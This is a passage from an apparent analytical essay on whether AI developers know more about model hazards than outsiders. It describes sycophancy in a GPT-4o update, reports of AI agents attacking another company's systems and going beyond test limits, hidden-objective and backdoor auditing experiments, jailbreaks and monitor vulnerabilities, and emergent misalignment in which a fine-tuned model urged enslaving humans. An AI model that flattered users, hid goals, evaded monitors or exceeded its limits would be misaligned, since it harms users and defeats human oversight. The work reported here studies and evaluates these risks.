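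More recent records show how engineers narrow down the cause of a fault. In a run by Marin, an open project that publishes its training logs, the error began to rise late in training. *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the log of a follow-up run, describes how the team traced the rise to the layer that turns the model's numbers into scores for words. The training signal in that layer had grown out of control well before the error rose, but only after the learning rate had become low. The team added a penalty to restrain the layer, checked in a short trial that it worked, and then fixed the main run. Someone who had watched only the error would have looked for the cause too late in the run.

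Experience can also make engineers overconfident. When Marin trained a model with 32 billion weights, its error kept spiking, although trial runs at 22 and 70 billion had gone smoothly. The standard remedy was QK Norm, a widely known technique that keeps certain numbers inside the model from growing too large. The smooth trials had misled the team into judging it unnecessary, and they admitted in the log that they had been "too proud, too foolish to try" it. They added it partway through, and the model soon caught up.

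Much of the work in these logs has little to do with the model itself. Zhang and colleagues attribute at least 35 manual restarts to hardware failures, and *LLM360 K2* (2025), which covers another openly documented model, reports hardware trouble almost every week. *L4* (2025), a study of failed training jobs, found that engineers needed to analyse the logs by hand in 89.9 percent of cases. Diagnosing these failures takes expertise, but an engineer can become very good at finding a faulty processor without learning anything about whether the finished model will give dangerous advice.

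### Learning what data and rewards do

Choosing the data and rewards has more to do with how the model will behave. Zhang and colleagues left some collections of text out of OPT's training data, partly because they had made training unstable in a much smaller model, but kept a large collection of Reddit discussions. OPT was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, but it also showed more stereotyped bias in most of the categories tested. Zhang and colleagues thought the training data probably explained both results, and suggested that the model had learned to recognise hate speech from unmoderated discussion.

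If they were right, they had learned something useful about how such data affects a model's habits. But they offered this explanation as speculation, after seeing the results. To confirm it, they would have had to train a second model without the Reddit data, which is very expensive for a model this large. Developers change rewards more often than they train new models from scratch, so they get more practice at seeing what rewards do. OpenAI had a lot of this practice by April 2025, but it still misjudged an update to ChatGPT that month.

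### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Since launching it the previous May, OpenAI had released five major updates that changed the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company trains an existing model further, partly with several reward signals that score its answers on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The balance among these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

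OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and fuller of the company's two accounts, describes the April update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The model's memory of earlier conversations seemed to make the problem worse in some cases.

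Before release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial, known as an A/B test, seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also spent a good deal of time talking to the model, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were working on related problems.

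OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few testers had misgivings. It released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the harm by changing the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

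In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up. In the second, it called the release "the wrong call" and said that the testers' impressions had been "hinting at something important". It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not involved, similarly thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison 2025).

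The episode is good evidence that experienced people can sense a fault before any test measures it. Like the breeder with the promising seedling, the testers had a correct impression that they could not fully explain. Their impression was also more informative than OpenAI's measurements, which covered other things.

The testers' unease is weaker evidence that they could judge the hazard. Feeling that a model is slightly off is much less than predicting that it will encourage someone's impulsive decisions, and the testers who worried about tone were at best close to the real problem. OpenAI also did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they object to half of all updates, one correct warning means little, and intuition generally deserves trust only where people have had regular feedback on their earlier hunches. OpenAI described the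 misgivings after the failure, when it had a reason to look for warnings that it might otherwise have forgotten.

The people who designed the rewards did worse than the testers. They had made five such updates to the same model, knew about sycophancy, and had tested each change separately, but they did not foresee the combined effect. OpenAI had not announced the update proactively because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle". In this case, practical knowledge was more useful for explaining the failure than for predicting it, and OpenAI called even its explanation an "early assessment".

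The episode also raises a problem for anyone who would defer to insiders because of their practical knowledge. Outsiders hear a company's decision but rarely the doubts of staff who disagreed with it. In April 2025, the most useful knowledge belonged to a few testers who couldn't fully justify it, and their colleagues overruled them because they gave more weight to the numbers. A legislator who deferred to OpenAI that week would have relied on the colleagues' judgement rather than the testers'.

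### From skill at training to judgement of hazard

A critic can accept that developers have all these skills but deny that these skills help anyone judge danger. Average error is a poor guide to rare behaviour, because a model that did something dangerous in one conversation in a million would have almost the same average error as a model that never did. A model can also learn a harmful habit during a smooth training run, because the error and the last layer's numbers can still look normal.

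Durán gives the example of two computer scientists who in 2016 trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported that it could distinguish criminals from non-criminals with about 95 percent accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the first result was not mere memorising. They had shown that the network could sort their photographs, but Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal because of his face. Likewise, OpenAI's successful prediction of GPT-4's error is good evidence that the company can predict error, but no evidence that it can predict harm.

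Defenders of this view can reply that a model's error has some connection with its abilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on some tasks, models begin to improve only once their error falls below a threshold. But this would help a developer foresee a dangerous ability only if she already knew the threshold for that ability, and she could learn it only from a model that had crossed it.

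The reply is stronger for knowledge of rewards. Someone who has seen what happens when a model learns from users' approval knows something about the risk to a user in distress. OpenAI itself connected the sycophantic update with mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. So practical knowledge of training is directly relevant to hazards that arise from a model's ordinary behaviour, even though it was not good enough in this case.

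But the harm a habit does also depends on who uses the model and for what. OpenAI admitted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Its safety evaluations had mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. A psychiatrist who had never trained a model might have been better able to predict how constant agreement would affect some of her patients.

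### What outsiders can learn from use

OpenAI's testers did their vibe checks by talking to the model, without training it, and comparing its answers with the behaviour they thought it should show. They knew the company's guidelines well and had seen many earlier versions of the model, but anyone who uses a model for several hours a day gets a similar sense of what it usually does. In April 2025 ordinary users could recognise flattery without knowing about reward signals, and OpenAI watched their feedback in the two days before it acted. Willison wrote about the emergency change to ChatGPT's instructions before the company's second account explained it.

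Insiders had one clear advantage here, since they could talk to the model before its release. If companies gave outsiders the same access, many could probably do this work just as well. OpenAI said it might let interested users test some updates early, so it evidently thought that people without training experience could help.

Using models teaches people much less about causes than training them does. A user could see that the new GPT-4o flattered her, but could not tell whether the ratings, the memory or the newer data caused this. Someone who trains models can remove one of these and see whether the flattery stops. Outsiders can gain some of this experience by training smaller models or reading other people's logs. But the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of openly released models, notes that developers have published complete logbooks only "on rare occasions".

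Outsiders can now also get some of the necessary skill by paying to use AI models. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well people and models choose experiments and interpret the results. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and set eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A separate AI wrote all the code, so participants differed only in how they chose and interpreted experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best expert attempt to reach the same result, although the margin of error was wide. A run with the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

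The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from chance. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its results varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. The tasks were also small and gave quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they retested used computing power only about half as efficiently as before, though with so few tasks this could have been chance. An academic can therefore buy competent help with small experiments, but she would still have to find out for herself what a company learned by changing the rewards of a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

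## The view that access is what separates insiders from outsiders

On a third view, access accounts for most of the difference between insiders and informed outsiders, and opacity makes that difference larger. A company learns a great deal from changing the rewards used to train a popular model because it has the model, the training records and the conversations that follow, none of which are available to an academic with the same skills.

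### Why opacity makes access more valuable

An engineer can calculate from a bridge's drawings whether it can carry a lorry, and so can an engineer at a rival firm who has a copy. But nobody can calculate what a frontier model will do from a description of how its developer built it. People have to run the model and observe it, so they can learn only about models they are able to run. If developers could explain their models well enough to produce something like drawings, outsiders could check safety claims by reading them. Without such explanations, whoever can run the most tests on the newest model will tend to know the most about it.

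The number of tests matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a tester tries *n* conversations that are independent of one another. The probability that she sees the behaviour at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If *p* is one in 100,000, a tester who tries 1,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the behavior, while one who tries a million is almost certain to see it. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so a tester who has seen nothing in 1,000 conversations can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. In a model with hundreds of millions of users, a rate below that could still cause a lot of harm.

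Testing on this scale takes computing power. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, more than most academics could spend. The figure covers all kinds of research help, not only tests, but it gives some idea of the difference in resources.

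More tests help only if they resemble the situations in which the danger arises. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o, for example, did not measure sycophancy. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to make sure that test results are informative about other settings. So an outsider with a better idea of what to look for may learn more from a hundred conversations than a company learns from a million. Once a model is on sale, its users together also try far more things than any company could. But each user sees only her own conversations, while the company can study patterns across all of them, as far as its privacy rules allow.

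### What outsiders can inspect

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, she can also inspect its internals, including the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers other material, such as the training data, source code and logs. Outsiders often get only black-box access, through the developer's API, and the developer decides whether they get even that.

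Outsiders who get access to a model before release usually have it only briefly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had 10 business days of API access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September (METR 2026). Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to judge whether the model had particular alignment properties.

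Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts how experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a single method, called a universal jailbreak, for getting past the safeguards on dangerous cyber requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But the institute was unable to test that version properly, so the public had only OpenAI's word for it. The institute evidently had the skill, since it had broken the earlier version, but it lacked access to the version that people were going to use.

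Even fewer outsiders have been able to look inside a closed model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to one. On models with public weights, white-box access had proved the most useful kind for finding harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

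Outsiders learn about a company's past failures mainly when somebody publishes them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described July's break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked that company's systems, as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI may dispute the count or the description, but if the allegation is roughly right, anyone who judged OpenAI's record from published incidents probably saw only a small part of it.

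A company may also fail to examine its own records, and access gives insiders an advantage only where they use it. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, by a former OpenAI employee, reviews what companies had published and raises the concern that they largely did not monitor their own staff's use of unreleased models. It calls for companies to at least log all such use and analyse the logs afterwards. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had internal monitoring systems by 2026, but the concern still applies to any record that nobody reads.

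### The "Right to Warn" letter

The best-known claim that companies know much more than they publish comes from their own staff. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies "possess substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how likely different kinds of harm are. They said companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They added that broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies themselves. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, signed under his own name.

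The signatories asked companies not to punish criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They gave no examples of the information they had in mind. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, complained in *The Open Letter* that they had concentrated on legal protection and neglected the problems with AI itself. Narayanan and colleagues went further and claimed that whistleblowers had revealed little new about the models themselves. The later testimony of one signatory, Saunders (2024), partly fits that claim. He told a US Senate committee that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own. Someone could reach that judgement about institutions without knowing anything secret about a model.

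But whistleblowers may have revealed little for other reasons. They had signed the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about, and they accepted in their letter that people reporting a risk should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they had nothing to tell.

Better evidence came in November 2026, from outsiders whom Anthropic had allowed to see its internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up its own AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the assessors could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. So, on this subject at least, a company did hold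 a good deal of private information that mattered for judging risk. But the finding concerns the pace of research and doesn't show that Anthropic has equally important secrets about how its models behave.

### Experiments that vary access

If access matters as much as this view holds, people with more access to a model should find out more about it. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on this, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to have a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They first taught it about a set of supposed errors in those programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had never been rewarded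 for exploiting.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could inspect the weights and the training data all found it. The fourth could only use the model through an API and did not find it.

The access view predicts this result, but four teams are too few to prove much. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the API team. That team might have been less skilled or less lucky. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which of the two an auditor needs.

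In February 2026, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger experiment. The researchers planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. These included flattering users, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a particular country. By varying how they planted each behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess it, they produced 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making 896 investigations per set. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as successful if any guess was right.

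The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with its best tool. With this tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings, and the model continued them as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Raw text without the second AI gave no improvement, so the gain seems to have come from the variety of the openings.

Access to the weights helped much less. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several tools that read or altered the model's internal numbers. On the models that were easiest to audit, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, the rate hardly changed. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, reduced success across all the models to 22.3 percent.

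*AuditBench* therefore supports part of the access view. A tester who can run a model in more ways than a chat window allows, and can make many varied attempts, finds more. But a company could give outsiders most of that benefit without handing over the weights. The experiment did not test the effect of seeing the training data, which may be what helped the three successful teams in 2025. It may also understate the value of the weights, because the investigator was a small model that often ignored useful tools or could not tell signal from noise in their output. Skilled people might have done better with the same tools.

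### How far open-weight models lag behind

Outsiders can get full access to a model by downloading one with public weights, but it will be behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months for the period since January 2026. On its capabilities index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

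One way to see what four months amounts to is to consider the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. If this length doubles every *d* months and open-weight models lag by *g* months, the best closed model can complete tasks longer by a factor of

$$R = 2^{g/d}$$

If the doubling time is also four months, *R* is 2. When the best open-weight model can handle a task that takes a person eight hours, the best closed model can handle one that takes sixteen.

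Other estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI*, found that one Chinese open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag in some fields, at six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks, standard tests that researchers give to many models. For each score, it measures the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight one. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones.

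| Estimate (2026) | Lag in months | *R*, if task length doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, one model, general ability | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 | 2.0 |
| *How far behind are open models*, public questions | 4–6 | 2.0–2.8 |
| Epoch AI, cyber skills | 6–7 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | about 7 | about 3.4 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private questions | 8–10 | 4.0–5.7 |

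The longer lags may be more accurate, because developers of open-weight models may have trained on public test questions, deliberately or not. But testers who keep their questions private often run open-weight models through outside hosting firms, which sometimes run them badly and make them look worse than they are.

The doubling time is also disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of real tasks that AI can complete, and that OpenAI's figures from its own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. If the doubling time were eight months, a four-month lag would amount to a factor of only 1.4. Naam could make this argument only because OpenAI and Google had published data on how their own staff use AI. He makes little use of data from Anthropic, which he says had released less detail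 than OpenAI.

All these lags are measured from a closed model's release, but the company's staff can use the model before then. If they have it two months early, their lead over an academic who waits for the API is two months. If she needs the weights, their lead is six months on Epoch's estimate, or a factor of 2.8 with a four-month doubling time. Narayanan and colleagues are right that a few months matter little for a three-year forecast, but a few months matter a great deal to someone who must decide whether it is safe to release a particular model next week.

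Release no longer gives outsiders access to some models and functions. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, and OpenAI released a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers could use the full functions. Companies withhold these functions because they are dangerous, so outsiders know least about the abilities that worry them most. The caution has some basis. OpenAI (2026) explains that outside testers sometimes get models with weaker safeguards so that they can measure what a model can do. In two such evaluations, run by external partners, the model's activity went beyond the limits of the test.

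An academic can use an open-weight model that matches last spring's closed model on benchmarks to study what harm people could do with a model of that ability, but not to find out how Claude or Astra tends to behave. Those tendencies depend on training that the companies keep private.

### Why better interpretability could widen the gap

Where a model's weights are closed, better interpretability could widen the gap between insiders and outsiders, even though it would make models less opaque. At present, people inside and outside a company judge a model mostly by its behaviour, and insiders have more behaviour to look at. If interpretability became reliable, insiders could also check what the model was computing, while outsiders would still have only its behaviour. Anthropic already had a small advantage of this kind when it looked inside Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model was treating the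 blackmail scenario as fiction.

Open-weight models partly offset this. Outsiders can build interpretability tools on them, measure how often the tools mislead, and criticise a company that relies too heavily on such tools. Nanda's team tested Anthropic's method on Qwen, and Axios reports that Google DeepMind released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. But an academic who has shown that a tool works on Qwen still needs Anthropic's cooperation to learn what it shows about Claude.

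For now this is more of a prospect than a fact, because the internal tools added little in *AuditBench*. How much the gap widens will depend on whom companies allow to use the tools on closed models. OpenAI has agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, examine its models during training. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of their findings, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

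### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can give selected outsiders access without making anything public. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic compares the idea to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any observer. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas AI companies choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them.

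Citing people familiar with the talks, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators could publish, and that by 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

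On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The most detailed is with Apollo Research, which will investigate whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers, and whether training gave them any incentive to do so. Talking to the finished model could not settle the question about incentives. The two companies' terms differ considerably, as Clubic's account of Anthropic's arrangement and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) show.

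| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves the staff in advance |
| Information withheld | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture and a few other categories | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, trade secrets or technical reasons |
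| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories fixed in advance | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

OpenAI has agreed not to hide information from Apollo just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Critics still think the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's work at OpenAI will be narrower than METR had proposed.

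Staff may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn and told CNBC that they had broken company rules on sensitive information. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them say they believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two will be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

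Anthropic's arrangements have drawn criticism too. The first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

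Early results suggest that outsiders with good access can judge some things as well as insiders, and occasionally better. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. In both cases, the company's own staff had built the system and missed the weaknesses.

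METR also reached its own view of Anthropic's models. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider who had read only the public version of the report could hardly have made that judgement with much confidence.

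Access did not remove all of the difficulty. METR's November assessment reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. On that question, full access left outsiders and insiders in much the same position. According to Mother Jones, the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they did not fully trust. Von Arx wants evaluators to be able to interview employees because "they help you find your blind spots". If she is right, outsiders need the practical knowledge of a company's staff as well as its files.

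The public gains less from these arrangements than the evaluators do. In a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR concedes that the redactions make it hard for anyone else to assess the evidence, so people must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. A legislator who reads the assessment has to trust METR about the risk instead of Anthropic.

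## Whether practitioners predict results better than others

A legislator choosing between METR's judgement and Anthropic's would like to know which has been right more often. Past predictions can also help test the views about opacity and practical knowledge, because practitioners should predict better than others if training models teaches them something outsiders lack, but not if opacity leaves everyone nearly level. Practitioners predict experimental results, model behaviour and the pace of the whole field, and someone good at one may be poor at the others.

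### Predicting the result of an experiment

People who train models constantly have to guess which of two ideas will work better, because they cannot try everything. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, measured how good such guesses are. Each pair of ideas, for example two ways of jailbreaking a model, came from a conference paper that had tested both on at least three benchmarks. The winner was the idea that did better on more of them. The predictor read a description of each idea, without the results, and had to name the winner. Random guessing would be right half the time.

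Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned five to each of five topics, such as reasoning or alignment. The researchers had published an average of 18.6 papers, and 68 percent had published on their assigned topic. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five experts picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, which is no better than chance.

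The best expert on each topic did better, and together these five people were right 60.0 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues treat this as a ceiling on human performance, but they picked the best experts after seeing the scores. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the average number per topic, the luckiest would get about 69 percent right on average, so the 60 percent is no evidence of skill. The experts agreed with their own group's majority 75.1 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 69 percent expected if they had tossed coins.

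The results were predictable to some degree. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a tool for finding older papers. This version was right on 64.4 percent of the same 45 pairs and on 77 percent of the full set of 1,585. Every pair in the full set included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did about as well as chance. The improvement therefore came from training on thousands of past results, far more than most researchers see in a career, and it didn't require anyone to explain why one method beats another.

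The model beat the experts by only seven of the 45 shared pairs, so the contest was closer than it looks from the percentages. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 35 and 63 percent. Wen and colleagues did not test laypeople, although laypeople could hardly have done much worse. The experts were also judging strangers' ideas from a summary. A researcher who has spent a year adjusting one model may predict her own next experiment much better than somebody else's, and this test would not measure such practical knowledge. When the more mathematically complex idea in a pair was the one that failed, its complexity often misled the experts.

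A more recent study tested AI models, but no people, on a related task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much a proposed change to a small machine-learning program would raise or lower its score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82 percent of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated how much the scores would change. The direction was probably easier to predict than in ordinary research, because Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse.

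The experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study of research taste worked on live problems, which requires some ability to foresee results, but they did not write down predictions that anyone could score. The study also doesn't compare experts from large companies with those from universities. So the research on experiments gives no evidence that ordinary experts can tell from a description which experiments will succeed, and it doesn't settle whether frontier developers can.

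### Emergent misalignment

A model's behaviour matters more to the public than the outcome of a benchmark contest. The best-known test of whether researchers can foresee a model's behaviour began by accident. Jan Betley and his colleagues had trained models to write insecure code for an earlier project on whether models can describe habits they have learned. They also asked the models whether they were aligned with human values, and the models rated themselves poorly. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post that collected the early reactions, Betley's team then decided to check whether the ratings were accurate.

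In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, each of which paired an ordinary request for code with an answer that contained a security hole, without warning or explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new coding tasks, as the researchers had intended.

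They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, suggested that a bored user take expired medicines, and advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

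In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the change depends on the intention the answers seem to express. A model trained to comply with harmful requests helped users who wanted to do harm but did not volunteer malicious advice, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

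The effect also appeared after training on lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers could also make the model misbehave only when the user's message contained a certain trigger word. A developer who tested such a model without knowing the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

### What the survey asked

Before publishing, Betley's team surveyed researchers to find out whether the result was predictable. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, described the survey when he announced the result in February 2025. The respondents did not know what the team had found. They read a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and rated how surprising each would be. Evans reported that they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

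This was a sensible guard against hindsight bias, since people who already know a result tend to think they would have expected it. But Evans's description omits how many people answered and where they worked, and he later called it a "little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The "preregistered" part of this research is a set of 48 extra test questions, not the survey. The team fixed these questions in advance to show that the effect did not depend on its original eight.

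Respondents also rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so someone who rated a result as highly surprising may have given it a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. The survey suggests that safety researchers in general did not expect the result, which fits the view that opacity leaves insiders little better than outsiders at predicting results. But the announcement did not separate staff of frontier companies from academics, so it can't show that insiders did as badly as outsiders.

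Betley's team claims in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that, to its knowledge, nobody had predicted this kind of behaviour. Several people disagreed after seeing the result. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon found the general phenomenon unsurprising, because chatbots learn to play characters that already exist in their training text, but was surprised that bad code alone could trigger it. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, said he had predicted it but was still surprised. He had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. Yudkowsky admitted that he "wouldn't have called this outcome".

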